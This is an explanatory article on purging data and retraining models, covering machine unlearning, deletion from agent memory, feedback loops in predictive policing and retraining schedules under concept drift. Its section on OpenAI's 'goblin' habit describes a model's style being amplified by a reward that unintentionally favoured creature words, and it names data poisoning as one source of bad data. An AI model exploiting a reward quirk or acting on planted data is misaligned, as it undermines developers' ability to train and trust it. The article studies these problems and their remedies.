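# Periodic retraining and data purging as a remedy for bad data in machine-learning systems

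## What does it mean to purge data or to retrain a model?

A machine-learning system gets its behaviour from examples instead of hand-written rules. Purging data means deleting stored records so that no later training can use them. Retraining means running the training process again, usually on newer or cleaner data, and putting the resulting model into service. A spam filter, recommender or chatbot that keeps taking in data will also take in mistakes, skewed samples, its own earlier outputs and sometimes examples planted by an attacker (data poisoning). One proposed remedy is for the operator to purge the stored data at intervals and retrain the model.

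Deleting a record from a database does not remove its effect on a model already trained on it. Everyday talk of "deleting data" hides this distinction, but whether the remedy works depends on it.

### Training data, weights and checkpoints

Training data are the examples from which a model learns. They can be emails labeled "spam" or "not spam", scans paired with a diagnosis or, for a large language model (the kind of system behind chatbots), an enormous body of text.

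A model's weights are the numbers that hold what it has learned. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) describes the usual way to train a neural network, the type of model behind most current AI. The training algorithm gives every weight a random starting value. It draws an example from the training data, compares the model's output with the correct answer, and computes a loss, a number that measures how wrong the output was. Then it shifts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats the process with more examples. Once training ends, the model answers from its weights alone, so deleting the training examples does not change its answers.

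A checkpoint is a copy of a model's weights saved during training. Engineers keep checkpoints so that they do not lose the whole run if it crashes. Rollback means returning a system to an earlier checkpoint or released version.

Developers usually train a language model in stages. In pretraining, usually the longest stage, the model gains most of its broad knowledge by learning to predict the next piece of text across a huge general collection. Fine-tuning continues training from the pretrained weights on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as good answers to customers' questions. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers or actions, people or an automatic test score them, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring ones more likely. Bad data can enter at any of these stages, as a false web page, a poor sample answer or a faulty score.

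### The record and its effect

An average is one of the simplest models. Suppose a system takes ten temperature readings, nine of 10 degrees and one false reading of 110, and stores their average, 20, as its prediction. Purging the data means deleting the false reading from the archive. The prediction stays at 20 until someone retrains the model by recomputing the average from the other nine readings, which gives 10. The purge has to come first, because recomputing with the false reading still in the archive would give 20 again.

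Companies make the same distinction in their notices to users. LinkedIn told members in 2024 that opting out of AI training "does not affect training that has already taken place" (Fortune, 2024). In *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?*, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, says that switching the setting off keeps a user's old and new chats out of future training runs, but the old chats remain part of runs already under way and of models already trained.

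In the temperature example, a system that kept the sum of the readings (200) and their count (10) can remove the false reading exactly without looking at the other nine, since (200 − 110) / 9 = 10. Cao and Yang (2015), in *Towards Making Systems Forget with Machine Unlearning*, built a general method on this idea and gave the field its name. The European Union's highest court had recognised a "right to be forgotten" in 2014, and Google had removed 171,183 links under it by that October. Cao and Yang wanted to address privacy, but also attacks on security software and annoyance to users. For example, a member of their laboratory lent his laptop to a friend who searched for the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, and the lab member kept receiving news about the show on his phone after he had deleted the search record.

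Cao and Yang's method rewrites a learning algorithm so that it depends on the training data only through a small number of sums. For example, if 40 of 100 spam messages contain the word "prize", a simple spam filter estimates the chance of that word in spam as 40/100. To remove one of those 40 messages, it lowers both counts by one and uses 39/99. Cao and Yang applied the method to a re-implementation of Zozzle, a detector of malicious JavaScript, and removed a sample's effect in under a second, while retraining took more than a day. *Making AI Forget You* (Ginart, Guan and colleagues, 2019) points out that linear regression, which fits a straight-line relation to data, allows a comparable exact correction.

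An operator can subtract a record only if they have kept the sums and still hold the record. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) notes that classical removal methods need direct access to the data they are meant to remove, while keeping that data prolongs the privacy risk. An operator who deletes the false reading first can no longer subtract it, but can still recompute from the rest of the archive.

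Even with the bad record in hand, the finished model does not always contain enough information to work out what retraining would produce. If an average of 20 included one reading of 110, the remaining readings average 10 if there were ten readings in total, but about 19.1 if there were a hundred. Radić, Singhal and Sanyal (2026) proved a general version of this in *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization*. In one of their examples, a learner is given positive and negative points on a line and returns the leftmost positive point as its cut-off. Two datasets can share that point but differ in the next positive one. Training gives the same model on both, but retraining without the shared point gives two different cut-offs. No procedure could determine the right cut-off from the old model and the deleted point alone, because the next positive point was in the remaining data and the model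 did not retain it.

### Why a neural network has no sum to subtract from

Neural networks learn step by step, and each step starts from where the last one ended. Subtracting the change made by a false reading therefore does not undo all of its effects, because the reading also altered later steps. For example, suppose a model has a single weight that starts at 0 and moves halfway towards each reading. The readings 10, 110 and 10 move it to 5, then 57.5, then 33.75. If the 110 is false, the weight should have gone to 5 and then 7.5. The false reading raised the weight by 52.5, but subtracting 52.5 at the end gives −18.75, which is as far below 7.5 as 33.75 was above it. The error remains because the false reading caused the final 10 to lower the weight by 23.75 instead of raising it by 2.5.

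With one weight and such a simple rule, anyone who had logged the order of the readings could still work out the correction. A large network has billions of weights, and the change to each depends on the current values of the others. Bourtoule and colleagues list further obstacles. Training draws its examples in random order, and parallel hardware can add more randomness. Many different settings of the weights fit the same data about equally well, so two runs on identical data can produce different weights, and a difference between two models does not necessarily come from a difference in their data. The researchers conclude that without a checkpoint from before the record entered training, the convincing way to remove its influence is to retrain from scratch.

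Cao and Yang had recognized the difficulty with step-by-step algorithms. They proposed correcting the sums and resuming training from where it had previously ended. This works when training reaches the same result from any starting point, which isn't guaranteed for deep networks.

Not every record leaves a trace that anyone could find. Most examples resemble thousands of others and have little effect individually. Nicolas Papernot, one of Bourtoule's co-authors, told Communications of the ACM that models tend to memorise outliers because they have too few similar cases to predict from. A freak error or a planted example may well be an outlier, so a model may memorise bad data that someone later needs to remove.

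### Systems that read stored data when they answer

Some systems store their examples and consult them for every query. A nearest-neighbour classifier labels a new photo by finding the most similar stored photos and taking the most common label among them. Deleting a mislabelled photo removes its influence on all later queries. Ginart and colleagues class this as "lazy" learning, which defers computation until a query arrives and makes deletion trivial.

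Document retrieval works similarly. A chatbot searches a collection for passages relevant to the question, and a language model reads them before it answers. If the operator removes an outdated price list from the collection, the next answer cannot draw on it, although the model's weights may still contain the old prices if the list was also in its training data. The third case is the saved memory of an AI agent, a language model that carries out tasks with software tools. Many agents write notes about their users and read them in later sessions.

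In all three, deletion immediately affects whatever the system would have read, but copies can survive elsewhere. In *Forget the Lineage*, Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane (2026) give the example of a user, Alice, who tells her assistant a new door code. That evening the agent writes a summary of the day and a separate fact containing the code, and a week later it writes a profile entry from the summary. Alice then has her message deleted, but the code survives in three other places, not counting backups. The summary retains deleted information, as the average did in the thermometer example. OpenAI similarly warns ChatGPT users that deleting a chat does not necessarily delete a saved memory created from it, and that deletions can take time to spread. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agent memory, found that across the research literature, deletion typically edits one copy but leaves the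 summaries and search indexes made from it.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents*, tested deletion by planting random secret codes in chat histories and then asking the agent to forget them. When they deleted only the original text, the code could still be recovered from summaries in about 20 per cent of cases, no better than deleting nothing from a memory made of summaries. Rewriting the summary from cleaned text, deleting it, or blanking out the code each brought the figure to zero. The deletion test covered only 50 histories, and real facts are harder to trace than random codes because a summary can paraphrase them.

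Commercial products are harder to inspect. In *FORGETMENOT*, Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026) gave five commercial agents invented personal details in June and July 2026, deleted all memory, and then asked about each detail. ChatGPT still revealed 26.7 per cent of them, Copilot 23.8, Replika 13.4, Claude 0.6 and Gemini none. In a second round, with cues such as "remember" in the conversations, Gemini's figure rose to 7.9 per cent and Copilot's fell to 1.9. The ranking of products is unreliable because the study used only two fictional users and the results changed so much between rounds, but every product leaked something in at least one test.

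A memory store can at least record what each note was derived from. Ameur and colleagues encrypt each note with a key that depends on the keys of everything the model saw while writing it, so destroying the key to one message makes every note derived from it, directly or indirectly, unreadable. An attacker holding all the files and current keys recovered 70 of 71 deleted secrets after ordinary deletion and none under this scheme. However, the scheme also destroys notes that contain nothing from the deleted message if the model saw that message while writing them. A note written from *f* messages survives the random deletion of a share *p* of them with a probability of roughly (1 − *p*)^*f*, so if each note drew on a hundred messages and 1 per cent were deleted, about 37 per cent of notes would survive. In their tests, the loss was 73 per cent with session-long summaries and 3.8 per cent when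 the model wrote each note from just four turns of conversation.

### What counts as removal

To judge whether data has been removed from a model that answers from its weights, researchers divide the training data into a forget set, which holds the examples whose influence should be removed, and a retain set, which holds everything else. The standard comparison is with a model trained from scratch on the retain set alone. Because training involves chance, Ginart and colleagues count an operation as deletion if the models it produces follow the same probability distribution as models retrained without the record. Exact unlearning meets that standard by retraining all or part of the model, while approximate unlearning adjusts the existing weights and aims to come close. *Position* (2026), a paper on loose uses of the term "machine unlearning", adds that changing a model's outputs does not by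 itself count as unlearning, even if it is useful.

This standard concerns only the influence of particular examples, which is narrower than what most people want from a clean-up. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (2026) points out that the retrained twin may still answer correctly on examples from the forget set, because it learned the same thing from other examples. Harmful patterns can persist for the same reason. If an employer deletes half of a set of biased hiring decisions and retrains, the new model can learn the bias from the other half and still fully meet the standard. Removing the effect of bad data when only part of it has been identified is a harder task, called corrective unlearning.

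### The remedies

Some of the available measures change the store, some change the weights, and some change both.

- Purging or discarding old data: delete records, by age or on suspicion, so that later training cannot use them.
- Scheduled retraining: train a new version at fixed intervals on whatever data the store then holds.
- Retraining from scratch: start from fresh weights and train on the data that remain.
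- Rollback: put an earlier checkpoint or released version back into service.
- Retraining from a checkpoint or by partitions: repeat only the part of training that the bad data touched.
- Further training on clean data: keep the current weights and train them on good examples.
- Approximate unlearning: adjust the current weights to cancel the influence of the forget set.

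## How does bad data build up in a system that keeps learning?

The right remedy depends on how the bad data got into the training set. It commonly gets in by four routes, and all four can affect a single spam filter. Suppose the operator retrains the filter every night on the day's mail and treats the folder each message ended up in as its correct label.

A single contaminated batch needs only one thorough clean-up, because no more bad labels arrive afterwards. For example, if an engineer imports an old file of messages with the two labels swapped, the operator can delete the file, then retrain without it or restore the previous day's model.

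Bad examples can also arrive at a steady rate. Some users drag newsletters they signed up for into the spam folder because it is quicker than unsubscribing. If this makes 2 per cent of each day's labels wrong, about 2 per cent of the archive is wrong, whether the operator keeps a month of mail or ten years. Deleting older messages doesn't change that share, and if the operator empties the archive, the next day's mail brings the errors back, so the operator has to check labels as they come in.

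The filter can also produce bad data itself. Suppose it puts a harmless message from a new sender in the spam folder. The user never looks there, so the message enters the archive as spam, and that night the filter trains on its own mistake. The next day it is more likely to misfile that sender's mail. This is a feedback loop, a cycle in which a model's outputs or decisions shape the data it is later trained on.

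Finally, correct data can become misleading when the world changes. Suppose nearly every email offering a job interview by video was once a scam, but a few years later most are genuine. The old labels were correct, but they now mislead the filter. This problem is called concept drift. Deleting records by age does make sense here, because the problem is that they are old.

An operator who checks records one by one will find a swapped label but may miss concept drift or a feedback loop. Under concept drift, each record was correct when it was recorded. In a feedback loop, every record can still be correct while the collection as a whole misleads, because the system's own decisions determined which facts entered it.

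### How accurate crime records can mislead

Predictive policing software uses past crime records to suggest where to send patrols. Officers record the crime they find where they patrol, and the software then trains on those records. PredPol, which the Los Angeles police used, treats crimes rather like earthquakes, with each one raising the predicted rate of further crimes in the same area by an amount that fades with time. In 2016 Kristian Lum and William Isaac simulated its use against drug crime in Oakland, California. The software kept sending officers back to the same neighbourhoods, and its predictions moved far from the estimated rates of drug use.

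In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) explained this with a model simple enough to solve on paper. One officer covers two areas, A and B. An urn holds a red ball for each crime on record in A and a black ball for each crime on record in B. Every day the police draw a ball at random, send the officer to the matching area and put the ball back. If the officer finds a crime, the police add another ball of the same colour. The share of red balls is therefore both the current estimate of A's share of crime and the chance that the officer goes there. The goal is for an area with 60 per cent of the crime to get 60 per cent of the patrols.

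The model assumes that officers find crime at an area's true rate and have no prejudice about whom to stop. The feedback loop appears even under these assumptions, which favor the software.

If two areas have equal crime rates, the officer's days should be split evenly between them. But if 60 per cent of the balls happen to be red, the officer spends 60 per cent of days in A and makes about 60 per cent of the finds there. The new balls arrive in the same proportion as the old ones, so nothing pulls the estimate back towards 50 per cent. The final split depends on the urn's starting contents and on early luck. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every split from 0 to 100 per cent is equally likely. If it starts with a hundred of each, the red share usually ends up between 43 and 57 per cent.

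Unequal rates make matters worse. Suppose a visit to A finds a crime 10 per cent of the time and a visit to B 11 per cent of the time. B should get 11/21 of the patrols, or 52.4 per cent. If *s* is the share of black balls, the chance that the next ball added is black is

0.11*s* / (0.11*s* + 0.10(1 − *s*)).

When *s* is 50 per cent, the formula gives 52.4 per cent, the correct figure. But the extra black balls send the officer to B more often, and when *s* reaches 60 per cent the formula gives 62.3 per cent. The result is higher than *s* for every value between 0 and 100 per cent, so the black share keeps rising. Ensign and colleagues proved that in the long run B gets all the patrols, although its crime rate is only one percentage point higher.

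Police records also include crimes that residents report. These reports don't depend on where the officer went, so they weaken the loop but don't remove it. Ensign and colleagues tested this with Oakland data, starting each urn with the historical records and then adding crimes at rates based on estimated drug use. They compared the neighbourhood with the most recorded incidents (609) first to the runner-up (379) and then to a randomly chosen neighbourhood (7). The figures below show the top neighbourhood's share in each pair. The figures for patrols and reports combined are derived from the researchers' formula, with the two kinds of record weighted equally.

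| Top neighbourhood's share | Against the runner-up | Against the random neighbourhood |
|---|---|---|
| Historical records | 61.6% | 98.9% |
| Estimated drug use (the correct share of patrols) | 56.7% | 61.0% |
| Long-run patrols, learning from patrol finds only | 100% | 100% |
| Long-run patrols, learning from finds and residents' reports | 59.9% | 65.9% |

The error shrinks as the police give less weight to what patrols find. Giving it no weight removes the loop, but then the software learns nothing from the patrols. The figures in the last row assume that residents report crime at its true rate everywhere, which the researchers suspect makes the results look better than they would be in practice.

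### Why deleting old crime records does not stop the loop

Oakland's archive was badly skewed, at least for the second pair of neighbourhoods, but deleting it might not keep the skew from returning. If the police empty the urn and start again with one ball of each colour, the black share in the example with rates of 10 and 11 per cent goes back to one half and then begins the same climb. With equal rates, a fresh start can do harm, because an urn with a hundred balls of each colour would probably have stayed fairly close to an even split, while one with a single ball of each can settle anywhere.

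Deleting data gradually does no better. In the Oakland simulations, every ball in the urn had a 1 per cent chance of being removed after each day's patrol, so an original ball had about a 1 in 23,000 chance (0.99^1000) of lasting the full 1,000 days. For the first pair of neighbourhoods, there was about a 4 per cent chance that any of the 988 historical records remained at the end. Yet when the urn was updated only with crimes found on patrol, the simulations still converged on sending the whole force to the top neighbourhood, and the results were similar without any deletion. Random deletion removes about the same fraction of each colour, so it does not change the balance between them, and new balls keep arriving in skewed proportions.

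Ensign and colleagues also simulated PredPol itself, retraining it every day on the previous 180 days of incidents and dropping older records. By the second half of the simulated year, none of the original records were left in its training data. Over 300 runs, its predictions swung widely and did not settle at the correct rates. Unlike the urn, the simulation did not move steadily to 100 per cent, but daily retraining on recent data still did not cure the problem.

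Changing how new records entered the store did work. In the urn version, when the officer finds a crime, the police draw a second ball and record the crime only if its colour differs from the first ball's. Suppose areas A and B both have a crime rate of 10 per cent, but the officer goes to A nine times as often. In 1,000 days, 900 visits to A turn up about 90 crimes, and 100 visits to B turn up about 10. The second draw keeps one tenth of the crimes from A and nine tenths of those from B, which leaves about 9 from each area, in line with their equal crime rates.

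The arithmetic works for any split. If the officer goes to A with probability *p*, a day adds a record for A with probability *p*(1 − *p*) times A's crime rate, and a record for B with probability *p*(1 − *p*) times B's crime rate. The factor *p*(1 − *p*) is the same for both, so the balance of new records depends only on the true crime rates.

This method throws away 82 of the 100 crimes in the example. The police could instead keep them all and weight each crime by one divided by the chance of a visit, so that the 90 crimes found in A would count as 100 in total, as would the 10 found in B. Survey statisticians use the same correction when some people were more likely than others to be sampled.

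The researchers filtered PredPol's input without changing the software itself. The predictions were still noisy, but they now fluctuated around the correct rates. The corrected urns also appeared to converge to the right shares, with or without residents' reports. So deleting records can help if the operator chooses them by how likely the system was to collect them, although deleting them by age did not help.

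The correction works only if the operator knows how likely each visit was and both areas still get some visits. Once the officer goes only to A, the second ball can never be a different colour, so no patrol find enters the records. Ensign and colleagues also acknowledge that their correction might fail because real crime reports are noisy and skewed by area and type of crime.

The same problem occurs outside policing, in areas such as hiring and lending. An employer learns how well people work only if it hires them, and a lender learns whether people repay only if it lends to them. If a lender's model turns down every applicant from some group, the new data will contain no evidence that the model was wrong, however often the lender deletes the old data.

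### How ChatGPT came to talk about goblins

A language model can also end up training on its own writing. When successive models train on earlier models' outputs, they can lose quality and variety, which is called model collapse. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a mostly harmless case that the company traced in unusual detail. Its models had started regularly putting goblins, gremlins and other creatures into their metaphors.

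In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that ChatGPT had become overfamiliar, and OpenAI began to check for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked colleagues to include those words in the check. Use of "goblin" had risen by 175 per cent since the launch and "gremlin" by 52 per cent, but this did not seem especially alarming at the time.

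With GPT-5.4 the increase was bigger, and OpenAI found that mentions of the creatures were concentrated in responses from "Nerdy", one of the personalities ChatGPT users could choose. Nerdy gave the model standing instructions to be playful and to avoid taking itself too seriously. It accounted for 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 per cent of its mentions of "goblin". Nerdy therefore mentioned goblins about 78 times as often per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

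The playful instructions explained some of this, but OpenAI suspected that training was amplifying the habit. The company had taught the personality through reinforcement learning, rewarding answers in the right style. It used Codex, its coding agent, to help compare answers to the same tasks with and without the creature words. Nobody had intended the Nerdy reward to favour these words, but in 76.2 per cent of the datasets OpenAI audited, the reward tended to give higher scores to answers with "goblin" or "gremlin".

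OpenAI applied the reward only when the model had the Nerdy instructions, but as training went on, creature words also became more common without them, by nearly the same relative proportion. OpenAI attributes this to a feedback loop. The reward favoured playful answers, some of which mentioned goblins, so the model mentioned goblins more often. OpenAI then used some of the model's answers as fine-tuning examples, which strengthened the habit. When OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, it found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". It also found that "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" had become verbal tics, while most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

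The evidence that the reward encouraged the habit is strong, since answers to the same tasks scored higher with the words than without them. It is less clear how the habit spread, because OpenAI's account includes no comparison with a model trained without the recycled answers. Those answers may have carried the habit into other styles, or they may only have added to a spread that reinforcement learning had already caused.

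### What OpenAI changed, and when it took effect

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured goblins, and filtered examples with creature words out of its training data. Retiring the personality reduced mentions of goblins in GPT-5.4's answers straight away without changing the model's weights, because users could no longer select the style that produced most of them.

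The other two measures, filtering the data and removing the reward, were for future models, and neither would have been enough alone. If OpenAI had filtered the data but kept the reward, the next round of reinforcement learning would probably have favoured the same words and put them back into the fine-tuning examples, much as skewed patrols would refill an emptied crime archive with skewed records. If it had removed only the reward, the next model would still have learned from the old answers that mentioned goblins.

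A purge can help only models that train on the data afterwards. OpenAI's purge came too late for GPT-5.5, which had already learned from the bad examples because its training started before OpenAI found the cause. It never had a Nerdy option, but it mentioned goblins and gremlins even more often than GPT-5.4. Employees who tried it in Codex noticed the goblins immediately, so OpenAI added an instruction to the prompt that the model reads before each task. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes the instruction, which bans goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons and other creatures unless one is "absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query".

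The instruction suppressed the habit but didn't remove it from the weights. OpenAI published a command that starts Codex without the instruction, for users who wanted the creatures back.

A quick test can easily miss a habit like this, so a few clean answers from a newer model would not show that it was free of the problem. The LessWrong forum post *goblin mode 24 hours later* reports that GPT models never brought up goblins during about an hour of simple one-off questions, with or without the Codex prompt. Yet the model-comparison site LM Arena had found evidence of the habit in its own traffic.

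There is little public evidence about later models. The launch announcement for the next generation, OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026), does not mention goblins. Zvi Mowshowitz's review of that release, *Better Call Sol The Workhorse*, lists among the signs of dramatic improvement a joke by OpenAI's Tejal Patwardhan about the lack of attention to "goblinbench", but gives no score. Help Net Security's *GPT-6 Sol and Luna arrive with 50% lower API prices* (2026) reports fewer "unusual turns of phrase" in two models that followed in September, which could include mentions of goblins, though the article does not name them. None of these accounts includes a count of creature words to compare with OpenAI's earlier figures, so they suggest that the habit faded but do not confirm that the cleaned data and the corrected reward eliminated it.

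## How often should a model be retrained?

Most research on this question is about concept drift, where the case for retraining is simple because a model trained on recent data should fit the present better than one trained on old data. The best interval depends on how fast the world changes and how much each retraining costs.

### How a model goes out of date

Concept drift is a change in the relation between inputs and their correct labels, so that the same email, for example, now needs a different label. Researchers call it virtual drift when only the mix of inputs changes, for example because a user starts getting more mail in Spanish. Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues point out in *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) that an operator can detect virtual drift without labels, but can usually detect a change in the relation itself only after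 someone has determined the correct labels. The survey *Learning under Concept Drift* (2020) uses "concept drift" for both kinds of change.

Drift can be abrupt, as when fraudsters switch to a new scheme overnight. It can also be gradual. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) gives the examples of machinery wearing out and patients aging. In recurring drift, an old pattern comes back, as with seasonal shopping. *Progress in sepsis prediction models* lists new testing equipment, changes in clinical practice and the COVID-19 pandemic among the causes of drift in hospitals.

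### The basic trade-off

Suppose each retrain costs *C*, including computing, testing and staff time. The new model starts up to date, but drift then makes it worse, and the daily losses from its mistakes grow by *a* each day. After *T* days they have reached *aT* per day and add up to *aT*²/2, the area of a triangle with base *T* and height *aT*. If the operator retrains every *T* days, the average daily cost is therefore

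*C*/*T* + *aT*/2.

A longer interval lowers the first term and raises the second. The total is lowest when one more day of waiting would save as much on retraining as it added in losses. This happens when *C*/*T*² = *a*/2, or

*T* = √(2*C*/*a*).

Suppose, for illustration, that *C* is $50,000 and *a* is $400 per day per day. The best interval is then √250, or about 16 days, at an average cost of about $6,325 a day. Retraining every week would cost about $8,540 a day, and retraining every 30 days about $7,670. Rough estimates of *C* and *a* are good enough, because even an interval half or twice as long as the best one adds only 25 per cent to the cost. If a retrain became four times as expensive, the best interval would double, so the best interval is longer for large models, which are expensive to train.

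The formula includes only losses that retraining resets to zero. If mislabelled examples in the stored data cost the operator another $1,000 a day regardless of the model's age, every schedule costs $1,000 a day more, and the best interval is still 16 days. Retraining more often would not reduce that extra loss.

When the world barely changes, *a* is close to zero and frequent retraining is mostly wasted. Zanotti (2025), in *On the retraining frequency of global forecasting models*, tested ten kinds of forecasting model on two retail datasets, one of which covers daily sales of 28,298 product lines at Walmart stores. Retailers commonly retrain such models whenever new sales figures arrive. Yet for nearly all the models, the accuracy of single-number forecasts hardly changed as the retraining interval varied from a week to a year. Retraining monthly instead of weekly often cut computing time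 by about 75 per cent. Forecasts of the range of likely sales lost a little more accuracy, up to 5 or 6 per cent at the longest intervals. Zanotti attributes the result to stable demand in both datasets, so it may not hold where buying habits change quickly.

### Three policies

In practice, operators rarely know *a* in advance, and drift may come in bursts. They usually follow one of three policies:

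- Fixed schedule: retrain at set intervals, whatever the model's performance.
- Error threshold: track the share of wrong answers among recent predictions, and retrain when it passes a limit.
- Drift detection: retrain when a statistical test finds that the error rate has changed. ADWIN, a widely used test, splits a window of recent results into an older and a newer part and signals drift if their error rates differ by more than chance would plausibly explain.

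Many organisations combine a full retrain every month or year with smaller updates when something urgent comes up, according to *Continuous validation, re-evaluation, decommissioning*, a training chapter on a European Union website.

*When to Retrain* (Dasari, 2026) used 3,933 simulated runs to test whether the two reactive policies do better than a fixed schedule by saving retrains for when the model needs them. Each run on synthetic data had 10,000 examples with two possible labels, and the rule linking inputs to labels began to change halfway through. The operator could retrain only 5, 10 or 20 times. Training and deploying each new model took time, during which the old one stayed in use and no other retrain could start.

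The table gives the percentage of correct answers after the drift began. In the first four columns of figures, the model stayed frozen between retrains. In the last column, it also adjusted its weights slightly after every example.

| Policy | Abrupt drift | Gradual drift | Recurring drift | Average, frozen model | Average, continuous updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed schedule | 70.3 | 71.2 | 56.0 | 65.8 | 77.1 |
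| Error threshold | 61.8 | 61.4 | 60.1 | 61.1 | 77.2 |
| Drift detection (ADWIN) | 61.4 | 55.2 | 57.8 | 58.1 | 77.2 |
| No retraining | 48.9 | 50.1 | 52.5 | 50.5 | 77.4 |

A model that was never retrained ended up doing about as well as a coin toss. The fixed schedule had the best average, and it also led on two real datasets. On records of network traffic, some of it malicious, the schedule reached 84.4 per cent, against 75.8 for the error threshold and 71.2 for ADWIN. The results were closer on loans from the lender LendingClub, with 70.4 per cent for the schedule, 66.7 for the error threshold and 69.2 for ADWIN. Dasari had only three versions of each real dataset, so the synthetic results are the firmer evidence.

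When the model was updated continuously, the choice of retraining policy made no practical difference. In 54 pairwise comparisons of policies across the three datasets, Dasari never found a gap that was both larger than two percentage points and large relative to its variation between runs. By the time any policy triggered a retrain, the model had already adapted. On the loan data, never retraining performed slightly better than the fixed schedule, because each full retrain used only a small set of recent examples and lost some of what the model had learned before.

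These runs tested how well a model follows genuine changes. If the new examples are wrong or planted, a model that updates after each one starts learning from them immediately rather than at the next retrain.

### Why the reactive policies did worse

The error-threshold policy mostly reacted to noise. Before the drift, the model was wrong about 23.8 per cent of the time, and the policy triggered a retrain when the error rate over the last 200 predictions passed 27 per cent. In a sample of 200, chance alone typically moves the error rate by about 3 percentage points, so it could trigger a retrain without any drift. When new models were ready after only 11 examples, the policy used its entire budget before the drift and could not retrain afterwards.

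Slower deployment unexpectedly improved accuracy after abrupt drift, from 49.3 to 71.7 per cent when each new model took 520 examples to enter service. This was slightly above the fixed schedule's average. The delay blocked many of the false alarms, which left some retrains for later. This suggests that a minimum wait between retrains would have prevented much of the waste.

ADWIN tended to retrain too little. When errors rise slowly, the older and newer parts of its window look similar, and under gradual drift it used only 30 per cent of its budget with a frozen model. It could also be too sensitive. On a fraud dataset that Dasari considered but left out of the main comparison, it spent its whole budget on false alarms in 51 of 54 trial settings. Only 3.5 per cent of those transactions were fraudulent, which made the error rate very erratic. Other tests may do better. Cerqueira and colleagues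 compared 14 detectors and found that SEED, STEPD and ABCD consistently outperformed the others, but Dasari tested none of these three.

The reactive policies did better under recurring drift, where the rule switched every 1,000 examples. They tend to retrain soon after each switch because errors rise, while a fixed schedule does so only by luck. The error threshold's lead of 4.1 percentage points was not statistically significant after Dasari corrected for the number of comparisons, so it could still be due to chance.

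The fixed schedule had a built-in advantage in this experiment. So few retrains were allowed that each false alarm wasted a large share of them, while a schedule always kept about half for after the drift. But a schedule only works as planned if deployment takes less time than the interval between retrains. An operator with 20 retrains would schedule one every 500 examples, but if deployment takes 520 examples, every second retrain has to be skipped and only about 10 take place.

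A reactive policy can beat a fixed schedule if it keeps track of its update budget. *RCCDA* (Piaseczny, Shisher and colleagues, 2025) describes a policy that keeps a running total, which rises with each update and falls by a fixed allowance over time. The policy updates the model only when recent performance has worsened enough to outweigh that total. With updates at one time step in ten on average, it reached 73.0 per cent accuracy on an image dataset with sudden, random drift, compared with 55.3 per cent for a fixed schedule. On a set of digit images with slower drift, the figures were 65.0 and 63.5 per cent, a difference well within the variation between runs. A simpler policy that combined an error threshold with a budget sometimes did worse than the schedule. The updates in these tests were small adjustments that took effect immediately, so the results do not apply directly to full retrains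 with a delay.

### Weighing a retrain against its cost

A drift detector can show that the error rate has changed, but not whether a retrain is worth the money. In *Cost-Effective Retraining of Machine Learning Models*, Mahadevan and Mathioudakis (2023) give the example of an estate agency whose customers mostly ask about mansions. If the prices of studio flats change, the agency's model becomes less accurate overall, but retraining would do little for those customers. Their method, CARA, measures the model's errors on new labelled data and gives more weight to data that resemble users' queries. One version retrains when the estimated loss from keeping the old model passes a threshold, which the operator first tunes on past data to balance that loss against the cost of retraining.

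On electricity-price data, this version of CARA cost 8 per cent more than the cheapest possible series of decisions, which the researchers worked out in hindsight. ADWIN cost 286 per cent more than that minimum, largely because it retrained 20 times on average, compared with 2.4 times for CARA. The extra cost on flight delays was 6 per cent for CARA and 86 per cent for ADWIN, and on forest types it was 26 per cent and 74 per cent. However, these totals rely on the same estimate of losses that CARA is designed to minimise. ADWIN's models were more accurate on all three datasets, by 2 to 14 percentage points.

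Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, based their costs on measured error rates instead. Their method forecasts the accuracy of the current model and possible replacements from the performance of earlier models, and retrains if doing so looks cheaper even under a pessimistic forecast. Over a range of retraining costs, it had the lowest total cost on six of seven datasets. CARA had a slightly lower total cost on the seventh, a flight-delay dataset.

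Their electricity results show that the right number of retrains depends on how heavily each one is weighed against wrong predictions. When one retrain counted as much as getting 90 per cent of one period's predictions wrong, the method almost never retrained. At 10 per cent, it retrained 2.5 times per run on average. ADWIN retrained about once in both cases because it doesn't use this weighting. With perfect foresight, the best number of retrains would have been 0 in the first case and 5.6 in the second, so the method still retrained too rarely in the 10 per cent case.

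### Harm that the error rate does not show

Dasari's simulations used a simple linear model and assumed that the correct label arrived right after each prediction. Large neural networks may respond differently to continuous updates, and labels often come late. A lender, for example, may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays. Cerqueira and colleagues note that monitoring errors is impractical when labels are slow to arrive, so some detectors monitor the inputs or the model's predictions instead. These detectors can be misleading. In the fraud dataset that Dasari set aside, 190 of 428 input features had shifted, but the model's performance did not consistently get worse.

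These studies measured lost accuracy, which is a bigger limitation for anyone hoping to remove harmful patterns. Both reactive policies in Dasari's comparison respond to the overall error rate, so they miss any harm that leaves it roughly the same. Suppose a lender's model misjudges 10 per cent of applicants, and one group makes up 5 per cent of all applicants. If that group's error rate triples to 30 per cent, the overall rate rises only to 11 per cent. That is below a threshold of 13 per cent, and a statistical test might need thousands of results to distinguish it from 10 per cent.

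*Emerging algorithmic bias* tracked models of surgical risk over ten years and found that predictions of pneumonia after surgery became less reliable mainly for men. This narrowed the gap between the sexes, so the model appeared fairer even though it was getting worse. *Rethinking radiology AI benchmarks* recommends reporting results separately for each relevant group of patients, because overall scores can hide such differences.

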